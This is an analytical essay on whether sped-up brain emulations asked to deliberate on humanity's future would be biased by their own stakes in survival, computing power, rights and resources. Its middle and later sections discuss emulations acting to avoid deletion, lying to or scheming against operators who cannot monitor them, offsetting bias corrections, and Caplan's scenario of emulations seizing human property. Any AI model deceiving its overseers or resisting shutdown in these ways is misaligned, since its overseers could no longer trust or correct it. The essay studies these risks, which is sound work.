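# Divergent interests of deliberators who know they are digital emulations

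## Emulated deliberators and the decision they would be asked to make

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology for copying a particular human mind onto a computer. A scanner would record the cells of a brain and the connections between them, and software would reproduce what those cells do, so that the copy remembers, reasons and talks as the person did. Writers on the long-term future have proposed running such copies much faster than a living brain, which would give them centuries of their own time to work out what humanity should value and what it should do with its future. But the copies may want things for themselves, such as rights and computing time, that people with ordinary bodies would not share, and this could bias their verdict on humanity's future in their own favor.

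An *emulation* is a working copy of one person's brain, and that person is its *donor*. A *biological human* lives in an ordinary human body. The *operators* run the emulations and receive their conclusions.

### Copying a brain and speeding it up

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to match the outputs of the system it imitates, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail. At minimum, they require a brain emulation to cover nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the wiring down to single synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals), distinguish types of cell, and run at the timescale on which neurons fire.

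In *The Age of Em*, a talk on his book of the same name, the economist Robin Hanson compares brain emulation to moving old software to a new computer. A programmer who makes the new machine imitate the old one can run the software without understanding it. Brain emulation would similarly move a mind to a computer without anyone needing to know how it thinks.

Nobody is close to emulating a human. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, the most advanced model of a whole organism is of the roundworm *C. elegans*, and it can move like a worm but cannot learn. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away. The LessWrong analysis predicts that human-level AI will come first, and that purpose-built AI will do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply than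 emulations could. Emulations would then be useful only for work that requires a particular person's values and way of reflecting. Deliberation about values is the obvious candidate, but even that probably wouldn't require emulations in the early years of advanced AI, according to the analysis, because researchers could interview biological humans instead.

A computer can run the same mind faster or slower. *Subjective time*, the time the emulation experiences, equals calendar time multiplied by the speed-up. At 1,000 times human speed, one calendar year holds 1,000 subjective years. Hanson estimated in an interview with the podcast Future Thinkers that a typical emulation would run at that speed. Hardware like today's would be far too slow. A realistic brain model has to update its neurons every tenth of a millisecond of subjective time, and all the chips have to synchronise before the next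 step. At five times human speed, each step can take 20 microseconds, which is achievable according to the LessWrong analysis. At 1,000 times, each step can take only a tenth of a microsecond, but a single round trip across the network between chips takes about ten times as long. With a fivefold speed-up, a thousand subjective years would take two centuries of calendar time, so getting an answer quickly would require computers of a very different design.

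### The long reflection

The case for so much thinking owes a good deal to the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice*, he proposed a *long reflection*, a period in which humanity, once safe from catastrophe, works out what it wants before making irreversible choices. *For A Deep Reflection*, a blog essay defending the idea, argues that people who settled space a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with them, and that moral theories still disagree about which futures are good at all. Totalism ranks a population by the sum of everyone's welfare. A critical-level view sets a threshold, adds up people's welfare above it and subtracts any shortfall below it. A galaxy full of barely happy minds could be close to ideal for a totalist and a disaster on a critical-level view.

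Ord has since explained that he did not mean to propose an exact plan, and the essay concedes that nobody could freeze progress for 1,000 years while people reflected. It suggests instead that AI might soon do more reflecting in a few years than humans could in a thousand. Fast emulations would shorten the process in a similar way, with human minds doing the thinking.

One commenter on the essay objected that any step of reasoning may be mistaken, so the longer people reason without checking their conclusions against the world, the more likely a catastrophic error becomes. Emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would be very vulnerable to such errors, because they would get only one year of news from the outside world for every thousand years they experienced.

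They would also have to remain themselves for that long. The LessWrong analysis calls the long reflection the hardest case to emulate, speed up and validate. Most brain models today keep the strength of every synapse fixed, which would prevent a mind from forming memories, let alone changing its views. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might be recognisable as the original person but have different moods and judgement, as someone might after long-term drug use. Even accurate emulations may deteriorate. Hanson expects minds to lose flexibility as they gain experience, and thinks an emulation could work for perhaps a century before a fresher copy has to replace it.

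### Christiano's proposal and its first readers

Indirect normativity is one approach to giving an AI a safe goal. Its supporters would specify the AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, rather than write them down directly (EA Forum, *Indirect normativity*). Paul Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) turned this approach into a precise definition that leaves the question of values to an emulated deliberator.

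*Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises how the definition works. Researchers collect detailed data about a real person, and the simplest mathematical system that would match the data serves as a virtual version of that person. The definition supposes that this virtual person has a lot of computing power and can copy himself. The AI's goal is whatever he would finally report his values to be.

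Part of the scheme's appeal was that people under threat of catastrophe could spend their effort on survival and leave the philosophy to someone with more time. Christiano offered it as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. In a later forum thread, *What is paul-boxing*, he judged that newer work had mostly superseded the modelling trick. He cared more about the other half of the proposal, which was to find out what a person would conclude by seeing what that person would actually do in favourable surroundings.

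Some of the first readers on LessWrong were delighted by the scheme, and others thought it avoided the work. One asked how intelligent the virtual person would need to be, since a village fool would fail. Another called it superficial to create an army of uploads (emulations) to solve a problem people could try to solve now. This reader argued that only a group with very little time and a great deal of computing power would have any reason to do so, and that making it the main plan would be like tackling global warming by first building a city on the moon.

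Defenders replied that nobody has to run the uploads. An AI can pursue whatever a certain program would output, given long enough, by reasoning about the likely output, much as a mathematician can prove things about a calculation too long to carry out. *The formal goal is a pointer* makes the same reply for QACI, a more recent scheme in which a formal goal only has to point at human values and the AI works out what they are. *The QACI alignment plan* also lists writings that present the scheme as a way to carry out a long reflection. The early sceptics answered that reasoning may be enough in principle, but in practice an AI might find no better method than to run the program, and might use enormous resources to do so. The proposal's author later added, as a minor worry, that the hypothetical humans would be so unlike real ones that they might reach bad conclusions, or at least different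 ones.

The deliberators' own interests matter whether the AI only reasons about them or operators run them as emulations, but they matter more in the second case. If the AI only reasons about them, there is presumably nobody to reward or switch off. Their self-interest could still affect the result, because an accurate prediction of what they would say includes whatever they would say on their own behalf. If operators run the emulations, they will go on living or stop, perhaps on terms that depend on their own verdict, and they may have a fair claim as well as a motive to be partial.

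### Twenty donors

Suppose the technology works. Operators scan twenty donors and run their emulations at 1,000 times human speed for one calendar year, giving each emulation 1,000 subjective years. They ask the panel one question: how should humanity divide future resources and rights between biological and digital lives? The operators intend to act on the verdict that the emulations deliver at the end of the year.

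The emulations would think much faster than their operators. A minute's wait for a reply would last nearly seventeen hours for them, and a weekend without the operators would last five and a half years. The LessWrong analysis's central estimate is that running twenty emulations, even at ordinary human speed, would take about 1 per cent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026. Current scanning methods also destroy the brain, so the donors might not be alive to consult afterwards.

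All twenty members of the panel are digital lives, so they have a stake in the question. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, raise the prospect of digital minds with "superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence". If they are right, a verdict that gave digital lives a very large share might be correct. But an outsider could not tell from the verdict alone whether the panel had reached it through argument or self-interest. A question about the suffering of wild animals would not raise this suspicion.

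Biological humans would still have some reason to trust the panel. Hanson describes a small-scale version of the arrangement in which an emulated president wants to start a war for reasons that must stay secret. A doubtful citizen, also an emulation, makes a copy of herself, and the president does the same. Both copies go into a safe, where the president's copy explains everything. Only one bit of information comes out, indicating whether the citizen's copy found the reasons persuasive. The citizen can believe it because she and her copy were the same person moments earlier.

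The panel can point to the same kind of link with its donors, but by the end of the year that link is a thousand subjective years old, and mistreatment could break it sooner. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a 2025 forum post, uses a sped-up emulation of a person to show that an agent can in principle share the aims of a less intelligent one. It also acknowledges that the emulation might scheme against its original if the original forced it to work.

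### Being an emulation, knowing it, and wanting something because of it

Each member of the panel is an emulation whether or not she knows it, and this fact (her *emulated status*) could affect her thinking even if self-interest played no part. The model of her neurons may be slightly inaccurate, or centuries in the company of the same nineteen people may narrow her outlook. Faults like these would remain even if she believed she was a biological human.

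Going by memory alone, a new emulation may well believe at first that it is the original human. Hanson remarks that people would have to convince it of what it is, because it remembers being the human up to the moment before the scan. It would have to learn the truth from the operators or work it out for itself. The operators might try to prevent that, but in the basic example they tell all twenty emulations on the first day.

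A deliberator who learns that she is an emulation may still judge as her donor would have. Her donor may also have campaigned for the rights of digital minds for years before the scan, in which case her change of circumstances wouldn't explain a vote for those rights. The troubling possibility is that she votes for digital lives but would have voted differently if she still believed she was biological. Even then, the reason might be something she learned from living as an emulation rather than anything she hopes to gain.

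Better copying would not remove this possibility. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* defines an emulation as a program that behaves "truly as a human" over long periods, and allows that this can mean behaving as a human who is running as a program would. A perfectly faithful emulation would react to learning that it is an emulation as its donor would have reacted on waking up in its place. Operators could find no difference between an emulation and its donor in a thousand ordinary conversations and still not know whether the two would reach the same verdict.

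### Whether anyone is there

The example assumes that emulations are conscious, meaning that they think, and probably feel, as their donors did. Holden Karnofsky's *Digital People FAQ* defends this with two thought experiments. In the first, someone replaces the neurons in Karnofsky's brain one at a time with electronic devices that send exactly the same signals. His behaviour never changes, so he never remarks that his thoughts are growing dimmer, and he concludes that he would never notice any dimming. If the finished network were then removed from his head and fed similar signals, it would be a digital copy of him. In the second, he tells a digital copy of himself that it is digital, and it still insists that it is conscious, by the same reasoning he applies to himself. He asks what rational ground he could have for thinking the copy wrong.

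An opponent can object that the neuron argument fixes every output in advance, so it guarantees that nobody would report a loss of consciousness but doesn't show that no loss occurs. Karnofsky also cites a survey in which 56.5 per cent of philosophers endorsed physicalism, roughly the view that everything is physical, and 27.1 per cent endorsed a non-physicalist view. The survey figures cover only physicalism, and his step from physicalism to conscious emulations rests on his impression of the field.

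Biological theorists of consciousness reject the assumption because they hold that consciousness is essentially biological and that no computer could have it. Functionalists hold that the right causal organisation is enough, whatever it is made of. A comment thread on Econlib (2016) quotes the economist Bryan Caplan as also doubting the assumption, thinking that emulations "wouldn't really be conscious anyway". A reader there asked why he expected a perfect substitute for a human mind that conveniently lacked this one feature.

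If the doubters are right that emulations would not be conscious, a verdict could not improve their experiences, and much of the case for counting their interests fails. But the emulations could still bias the verdict. As Karnofsky points out, unconscious copies of people would still believe themselves conscious and could still work to preserve what they value. Twenty of them could spend a thousand subjective years arguing sincerely for digital rights, and the operators might then give a large part of the future to beings that cannot enjoy it.

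## What an emulation has at stake that a biological human does not

Each member of the twenty-donor panel needs a computer to run on and somebody to pay for it. A biological human needs food and shelter, but nobody has to choose to keep her running, and killing her is legally murder. Most of what an emulation stands to gain from the verdict follows from this difference.

### Existence, speed and copies

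Her most obvious interest is in continuing to exist. A verdict could serve that interest by forbidding operators to delete emulations without their consent, or by requiring somebody to pay for their computers. Shulman and Bostrom explain that digital minds might need such protection because an owner can immediately replace an old mind with a newer, more productive one on the same hardware, so competition could lead owners to erase obsolete minds very often. Minds capable of living for a long time could then expect to die young. If dying young is an especially great loss for someone who could have lived for a long time, these minds would have a strong claim to whatever would extend their lives.

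Pausing an emulation does less harm. She would feel no gap, but if the operators paused one panel member for a calendar month, her nineteen colleagues would have lived another 83 years by the time she came back.

Each donor has only one emulation, so deleting a member of the panel late in the year would erase centuries of experience that nobody else has. Hanson expects emulations to fear the end of a single copy much less than people fear death, since other copies with nearly the same memories would usually carry on. That is little comfort to the panel's members, who have no such copies.

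Computing power matters to an emulation because running faster gives her more subjective time, which Shulman and Bostrom argue is the right measure of how much someone gains from a longer life. If she had fifty calendar years ahead of her, she would live fifty subjective years at human speed and 50,000 at the panel's speed. The hardware she needs grows roughly in proportion to her speed, until that speed nears the limits of the technology. She can therefore keep spending money to gain subjective time long after a rich biological human has run out of treatments to buy. She would gain a great deal from a verdict that treated computing power as a basic need, or reserved a large part of the world's chips for digital minds.

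An emulation also has to care who owns the computer she runs on, because the owner controls everything she sees and feels. Nobody has that much control over a biological human's surroundings. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (Karnofsky, 2021) considers a rule that would let server owners run whatever they liked. Under that rule, people could experiment on copies of her, force them to work, or publish her file so that strangers could do the same. A kinder owner could use the same control to free her from hunger, disease and violence.

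An emulation may want to copy herself for company, for help with work or as insurance against deletion. But she will also want to stop other people from copying her, and perhaps to stop other emulations from copying themselves. A panel of twenty that doubled its numbers every month would have nearly 82,000 members after a year and about 336 million after two. Shulman and Bostrom warn that such growth could push wages down towards the cost of running a digital mind, and the original twenty would then be competing with all the others for work. A self-interested emulation might therefore want strict limits on copying, just as a biological human would.

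### Personhood, property and a vote

Biological humans in most countries have legal rights from birth and the vote from a certain age, without having to argue for either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that digital people will have no legal rights by default. It says there is a case for letting them own property, make contracts and sue humans who harm them, but warns that some rights could give digital people more legitimate power and so make it easier for them to take over.

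*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, an imaginary emulation. Her mind is much like an ordinary adult's, so she seems to have a similar interest in politics, but she cannot vote, own property or freely enter a binding contract. Her makers look after her well-being when it is profitable, and they don't let her develop political views in case these annoy their customers. A verdict that gave digital minds the right to vote and own property would transform Emma's life but give her donor nothing new.

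Some kinds of legal personhood would do little for an emulation. A corporation is a legal person, but only as a convenient fiction. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes a proposal to give robots a similar status so that accident victims could claim compensation from someone. The proposal's supporters did not intend to give robots human-like rights. An emulation with that status might be liable for any damage she caused and still have no protection from being switched off. She would want personhood with fundamental rights, and the paper reports a growing consensus that this is the only kind worth considering for AI.

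A right to vote also raises the question of how to count emulations. If every copy had a full vote, digital minds could soon be a huge majority and control taxes and property rules. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who copies herself might have to share her vote with her copies, a rule they think people would accept if humans could copy themselves. Hanson thinks that votes weighted by speed might work better than one vote per emulation. At the panel's speed, its twenty members would then have as many votes as 20,000 biological humans, rather than 20, so the panel would have a large stake in which rule it chose.

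### Super-beneficiaries

An emulation's interest in how much of the future goes to digital lives is less personal, because nearly all of those lives would be other people's. Shulman and Bostrom call a being a *super-beneficiary* if it gets far more well-being from a given amount of resources than a human does. The idea builds on Robert Nozick's "utility monsters", which gain so much from other people's sacrifices that a utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone to them.

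Digital minds could have very strong claims to resources partly because they might need so few to survive. They need no farmland or housing, and they do not age or fall ill. If, as in Shulman and Bostrom's example, the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Faster hardware would let each mind fit more life into a calendar year, and rapid copying would multiply the number of minds with a claim.

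An emulation made today would be far more expensive to keep than a person, based on the LessWrong analysis's estimate of the chips required. Shulman and Bostrom's case depends on hardware becoming much cheaper. Running an emulation faster would not lower the cost of each subjective year, because a mind at twice the speed needs about twice the hardware.

Emulations would also be weak super-beneficiaries compared with minds designed from scratch. Some of the routes to being a super-beneficiary that Shulman and Bostrom describe involve more intense pleasures than any human can feel, or preferences that are very easy to satisfy. An unmodified emulation has her donor's capacity for pleasure and gets bored as her donor did.

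*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that Shulman and Bostrom confuse two ways in which digital minds could outweigh humans. An individual mind might be better than any human at turning resources into well-being, or digital minds might simply be very numerous. The objection is fair, and the two cases affect a panel member's interests differently. She gains if the world decides that a fast mind that needs few resources, like hers, has a strong claim to them, but she gains nothing personally when a trillion strangers are created. If she voted to create them, loyalty to her own kind or sincere moral conviction would explain her vote better than selfishness.

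### A basic income for humans and digital minds

Some people propose a universal basic income, a regular tax-funded payment to everyone, as a remedy for unemployment caused by AI. Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if digital minds had an equal claim to it.

Suppose a human needs $10,000 a year to survive and a digital mind needs $100. A community has $20 million a year to share equally among 1,000 biological humans, so each receives $20,000. If it admits 1,000 digital minds on equal terms, everyone receives $10,000, which is just enough for the humans. But if the digital minds then double their numbers every month, there will be 200,000 recipients in less than eight months, and each will receive $100 a year. That is enough to run a digital mind for the year, but a human could live on it for less than four days.

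The humans would do no better if the community sent its money wherever it would support the most life, since even at the beginning $100 would support a digital mind for a year. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the community would have to favour humans over minds with at least equal moral status and greater need, restrict how fast digital minds could reproduce, or do some of both. Most people would consider the same restrictions an attack on reproductive liberty if a government imposed them on humans.

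The example assumes the fund does not grow with the population. If digital minds earned much more than they cost to run, taxes on their work could support everybody. But rapid copying might drive their wages down almost to that cost, leaving little to tax.

A panel member's donor would starve long before the payment became too small to support the panel member, so she could be relaxed about the first few months of growth. Once the payment fell towards $100, she would be in danger too and would wish the community had limited copying earlier.

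### Dividing everything

Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all the resources of the far future to humans, giving them all to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. A utilitarian who wants the largest total of well-being would consider the split about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary humans might find it at least 90 per cent as desirable as having everything themselves, because digital minds could make the world so rich.

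Whether 0.01 per cent of future resources would be enough for biological humans depends on how much those resources grow. Humans would have as much as they have today if resources grew ten-thousandfold. If resources grew a millionfold, humans would have a hundred times today's total, but if they grew only a thousandfold, humans would have a tenth of it. Resources could not grow ten-thousandfold until some time after the first emulations, and until then the panel and biological humans would be competing for the same chips, energy and land.

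Even with enough growth, the agreement might not last. Once digital minds outnumbered and outpaced humans, they would have the power to take the remaining 0.01 per cent. Utilitarians among them would also have a reason to take it, because even that small share could support an enormous number of digital lives. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to keep the agreement and would pass this wish on to the minds they design, but leave open whether it would be wrong to engineer minds to consent. Emulations, however, would come with their donors' preferences.

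The panel might also lose out. The split gives nearly everything to super-beneficiaries, and minds designed for that role would fill it better than emulations of ordinary people. Shulman and Bostrom mention "obsolete digital minds" alongside humans as possible victims of falling wages. A panel member who recognized this might side with her donor and demand protection for all existing people, biological or emulated, against newer and more efficient minds.

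### Four fates after the verdict

How much this matters to a panel member depends on what will happen to her when the year ends. Her stake is how much better or worse she can expect to fare if the panel favours digital lives than if it does not. If no verdict could change her fate, she has no selfish reason to prefer one verdict to another, even if that fate is terrible.

Suppose the operators plan to delete all twenty emulations. The panel's question covers the rights of digital lives, so each member would be voting on whether she survives. The operators could remove this personal stake by announcing that the verdict would apply only to later emulations. The members would then have nothing to gain for themselves, but they might be angry and might want to spare others the same fate.

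The operators could instead stop the emulations and store their files. Nobody would be lost for good, but a stored emulation cannot complain, work or pay for her own restart. She would depend on strangers wanting to run her again, so she would benefit from cheap computing, public sympathy for digital people and a legal duty to restart stored minds. If a favourable verdict raised her chance of a restart from one in ten to one in two, and she could expect to live another 1,000 subjective years once restarted, the verdict would add 400 subjective years to her life on average.

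If the operators promise to keep the panel running but continue to own the computers, its members have a reason to please them. If the operators clearly prefer biological humans, self-interest could push the panel towards a verdict *against* digital lives. The members would also care about the terms on which they are kept running. Karnofsky imagines digital people who finish a task and then retire to a pleasant virtual life at very low speed. At a thousandth of human speed, a retired panel member might cost a millionth of what she cost during the deliberation, but she would experience only about five weeks per calendar century.

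Release with rights would remove both the fear of deletion and the need to please, provided the operators guaranteed it whatever the verdict. The emulations would still care about taxes, voting rules and the price of computing, much as biological citizens care about pensions. These interests might last unusually long, because an emulation can continue for as long as someone runs her computer. If the operators released the emulations only if the verdict favored digital rights, however, the stake would be the largest of all, because the panel would be choosing between its own freedom and whatever happened otherwise.

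### Questions on which their interests agree

An emulation has no more at stake than her donor in most questions about how biological humans should treat one another or wild animals. She has as much reason as anybody to avoid war and the collapse of civilisation, since her computers need electricity and repairs. Shulman and Bostrom also see common ground in preventing extremely bad lives. Humans can thrive without creating miserable digital minds, so an agreed policy could include a ban on producing them in huge numbers, even if it required some sacrifice from humans.

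Emulations also have a stake in some questions that appear neutral. Clean air and cures for disease matter less to them because they have no biological bodies, so a panel of emulations choosing between medical research and faster chips would not be impartial. Whether emulations count morally depends on which theory of consciousness one accepts. In population ethics, totalism, which adds up everyone's welfare, gives a strong reason to fill the future with digital lives.

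A selfish emulation might still prefer a person-affecting view, on which morality is about making people happy and gives us no reason to create happy people. This view would give no weight to the trillions of digital minds that might otherwise exist. But the panel members already exist, and running them faster would benefit them as individuals. If the panel endorsed this view, its members could get plenty of computing power without anyone being obliged to create their competitors.

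### Whether digital minds would press their claims

Having an interest in rights is different from demanding them. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad asked 67 people in February and March 2025 what digital minds might do. The participants were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked participants to consider only those that could be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a human.

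Participants estimated how likely it was that, ten years after the first digital mind, at least 10,000 digital minds would consistently make certain claims without prompting. The median answer was 88 per cent for claims to have good or bad experiences, 80 per cent for claims to deserve legal protection from harm, and 70 per cent for claims to deserve civil rights such as self-ownership or the vote. The averages were lower, at about 76, 69 and 57 per cent, because some participants were much more doubtful.

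These figures are weak evidence of how common such demands would be. As participants pointed out, 10,000 could be a tiny part of the population. Caviola and Saad also acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important. Most important for the panel, participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system, made by 2040. Several expected companies to train such systems not to ask for rights. An emulation starts with the wishes of a person who has had rights all her life, so she seems more likely to ask for them.

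The median participant thought that within ten years half of citizens would support basic protection from harm for digital minds, but only 30 per cent would support civil rights for them. If the panel believed this, its members might see the verdict as their best chance of getting rights that voters would refuse them. Participants gave less support to the idea that super-beneficiaries would soon dominate. The median forecast was that minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare would account for 7.5 per cent of all digital welfare after ten years, and the most common answer was zero.

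Caviola distinguishes *willing digital servants*, which are content to be property and to be switched off, from *self-determining digital minds*, which want to own themselves and choose how to live. A digital version of a human belongs in the second group. He thinks people might recognise such minds as moral equals, freely give them pay, property and votes, and as a result lose control of the economy and then of politics, though he is very unsure how plausible this is. He considers an arrangement in which biological humans control Earth and digital minds control the rest of the accessible universe. This resembles Shulman and Bostrom's unequal split, but divides by territory instead of by percentage, and it would need the same restraint from the stronger side.

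### Descendants or rivals

Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan thinks that restraint would soon fail if emulations were really like us. In a summary of his views on Econlib, he says that biological humans would stay in charge of robot-like emulations, but that humanlike ones would probably do terrible things to the first biological humans they met. He expects humanlike emulations to form a separate identity and social world within a few of their own generations. They would vastly outnumber biological humans, who would own most of the wealth but no longer do any useful work. Caplan considers these the preconditions for an ugly, perhaps even genocidal, conflict.

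In a longer review on Econlib, Caplan supposes that each generation of emulations has only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humanity's property. Because emulations live through millennia in one calendar year, he puts the chance of a seizure within that year at around 40 per cent. That figure requires about a hundred generations. At 1,000 subjective years per calendar year, each generation would last only ten years; with 25-year generations, the risk would be 18 per cent. Caplan offers no evidence for the 0.5 per cent, and his calculation assumes that the risk per generation stays the same however long the peace has lasted, although he expects it to rise.

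In a passage the review quotes, Hanson suggests that emulations might spare biological humans for the same reasons we do not kill retired people and take their savings. We refrain partly because killing them would threaten the laws and markets that everyone relies on, and partly because we know and care about many of them. When Caplan attacked this, Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what would happen after the first year or two. Caplan then asked on Econlib what was wrong with his own argument, though Hanson had already conceded much of it.

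Caplan does not worry about this, because he expects employers to copy only docile people. Hanson disagrees in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias, arguing that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. Docility would in any case be poor protection for the panel. Operators who chose donors for obedience might be safe from revolt, but they would have no reason to trust such people to tell them something unwelcome about ethics.

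The two economists also disagree about how bad it would be if emulations replaced biological humans. Caplan objects to Hanson calling emulations the reader's "descendants", a word Caplan would keep for biological humans. In an exchange on Econlib (2016), Hanson rated possible futures from 0 to 10. He gave a 2 to a future in which humans never develop AI and eventually die out, and a 5 to one that reaches the age of emulations. If biological humans died out a year into that age, he would lower the score only to 4.9. Caplan said their extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that even an infinite number of emulations would not make up for it. Hanson answered that a loss of 0.1 is a huge harm when the total is so large.

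Hanson thinks his descendants will differ from us as much as we differ from our ancestors, and he writes in a summary of his book that they "reject many of the values we hold dear". In *Forage vs Farm Future* on Overcoming Bias, he suggests that the stoicism, self-sacrifice and self-control of farming societies might suit them. Caplan replies that human nature hardly changes, and that he finds Shakespeare's characters more believable than modern ones.

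Both forecasts fit an economy of competing emulations better than they fit a panel of twenty. Hanson's emulations live close to subsistence, and most are copies of the few people who do best at work. The panel's members do not have to compete for their living during the year. The separate identity Caplan predicts develops over generations, but the panel has only one generation, and every member remembers being a biological human. Each has her donor's memories, promises and political commitments. Her children will be only a year older when she gives her verdict. If the scan killed her donor, they may regard her as their mother and want her to survive as much as she does. People who hope to become emulations would also have a stake in her rights.

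Her loyalty would still have to last a thousand years, and nobody knows whether affection can. Caviola raises a problem that would remain even if it could. He imagines a group of humans who would need a trillion dollars of support in total to have good lives. A society with ordinary values might humanely phase the group out, and digital minds might come to think of biological humans in the same way, even if they still cared about us and held no values that we lack.

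## Whether a personal stake would change their conclusions

A panel member could stand to gain a lot from one verdict and still give another, just as people sometimes vote for taxes they will have to pay. Her stake will change her verdict only if it changes what she believes, whom she cares about, or what she is willing to tell the operators.

### Three ways a stake could reach the verdict

Self-serving reasoning would be the hardest to notice in an emulated deliberator, because she would be sincere. Suppose she reads one essay arguing that digital lives deserve half of all future resources, and another arguing that they deserve a tenth. She enjoys the first and spends a week looking for a flaw in the second. The flaw she finds may well be real. After a few centuries, she has refuted hundreds of objections to digital rights and hardly any arguments for them, and she honestly reports that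 the case for digital rights is strong. Operators who read her diary would find no sign of deceit, but they might learn more by changing her circumstances. If fear of deletion was driving her reasoning, an unconditional promise to keep her running should weaken her support for digital rights, provided the operators made it before her views hardened.

Such a promise would not help if she had come to think of digital minds as her own people, because she would favour them even when she had nothing to gain. Caplan's forecast that emulations would form a separate identity describes this kind of change. Operators might notice it in her writing, as "we" gradually stopped including biological humans. But they could easily mistake it for moral progress, since someone who has lived among digital people for centuries also knows more about them than her donor did.

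She might also lie, reporting that digital lives should get 60 per cent of future resources when she privately thinks 40, because she expects the operators to discount her answer. A lie leaves evidence that sincere bias does not, such as private notes, a colleague who objects, or a different answer when she thinks nobody will act on it. If all twenty members were lying, any one of them could expose the others. But the panel would live through 20,000 person-years in one calendar year, and the operators could read very little of what its members said to each other. Subtracting a fixed amount from every answer to correct for bias would make matters worse, because a member who knew about the correction could add the same amount before reporting.

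### Bargainers who knew which side they were on

The best laboratory evidence for sincere self-serving reasoning comes from a mock lawsuit. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of people the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One person in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before negotiating, both wrote down what they considered a fair settlement and guessed what the real judge had awarded, with a small bonus for a close guess. Some pairs learned their roles before reading the testimony and others afterwards.

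Among pairs who knew their roles from the start, the motorcyclists' guesses were about $18,500 higher than the drivers', and 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle. Among pairs who learned their roles after reading, the gap was about $7,000 and only 6 per cent failed to settle. Since the bonus rewarded accuracy, players had little reason to lie about what they expected the judge to do. Knowing their side seems to have changed how they read the evidence.

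The players had held their roles for only a few minutes and stood to gain only small sums. A panel member has far more at stake, which could make her more biased or more careful. In the basic example, the operators tell the panel members on the first day that they are emulations, so each member does all her reading already knowing which side she is on. The experiment also had two opposing sides, so averaging a motorcyclist's guess with a driver's would cancel much of the bias, but all twenty panel members are on the same side.

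### Men with low draft numbers

In December 1969, the United States government gave many young men a personal stake in the Vietnam War at random. It held a lottery that put the 366 possible birthdays in order, and men with low numbers would be drafted first. For *Caught in the Draft* (2011), the political scientists Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker used surveys of people who had left high school in 1965. Researchers had first interviewed them that year, so Erikson and Stoker could compare the respondents' politics before and after the lottery.

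Men with low draft numbers became more opposed to the war, more liberal and more likely to vote Democratic than men with safe numbers. They were also more likely to leave the party they had supported. The New Republic's *The Lottery That Made Some Boomer Men Liberal* reports that the shift towards the Democrats was permanent, and that men with low numbers still viewed the war more negatively in 1997. Their wider political views moved back towards those of other men as they aged.

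These results come from only 260 men, and the lottery had no detectable effect on those who had not been heading for college. One possible reason is that college students had been able to postpone military service, so the lottery put them in danger when many of the others had already served or been rejected. A stake may change someone's politics only if it arrives as a shock, as it would for a new emulation who remembers being a biological human that morning.

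A draft lottery number is not evidence about whether a war is just, so a perfectly impartial man would not have changed his mind on learning his. But a man at risk of being drafted had more reason to study the war, and he may have understood it better than a man who could safely ignore it. The comparison shows that the stake changed opinions, but not which group was closer to the truth. Operators who found that emulations disagreed with their donors would face the same difficulty.

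Fear of being drafted also led some men to switch parties, which affects how they vote on other issues, such as taxes and schools. Similarly, a panel member who began by worrying about deletion might end up with different views on population ethics, and the operators could miss the connection if they looked for bias only in her answers about deletion.

### People who write their own constitutions

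Constitution-makers resemble the panel more closely, because they argue as a group about rules that will later govern them. The political theorist Jon Elster argued that legislators who draft a constitution will tend to strengthen the legislature. He therefore wanted specially elected assemblies to write constitutions without involving ordinary legislatures.

In *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?* (2009), Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount tested this on national constitutions dating back to 1789. They scored each text from 0 to 1 by how many of 21 powers it gave the legislature.

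| Who wrote the constitution | Number of constitutions | Average legislative power |
|---|---|---|
| A special assembly that then disbanded | 103 | 0.38 |
| A special assembly that then became the legislature | 26 | 0.41 |
| An ordinary legislature | 178 | 0.37 |
| The executive | 84 | 0.30 |

When ordinary legislatures wrote constitutions, they gave themselves no more power than special assemblies gave legislatures. Constitutions written by executives gave legislatures about one and a half fewer of the 21 powers. In Nigeria, for example, the Armed Forces Ruling Council had the final edit of a constitution and rejected as tautological a clause that would have made it a crime to take part in a coup.

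The result for executives is weaker evidence of self-interest than it looks, because a country with a dominant ruler is likely both to let him write the constitution and to have a weak legislature. The same problem makes the result for legislatures more convincing. Countries that favour strong legislatures would probably let them draft the constitution, which should have made legislatures look self-interested even if they were not, but Ginsburg and colleagues found no sign of self-interest.

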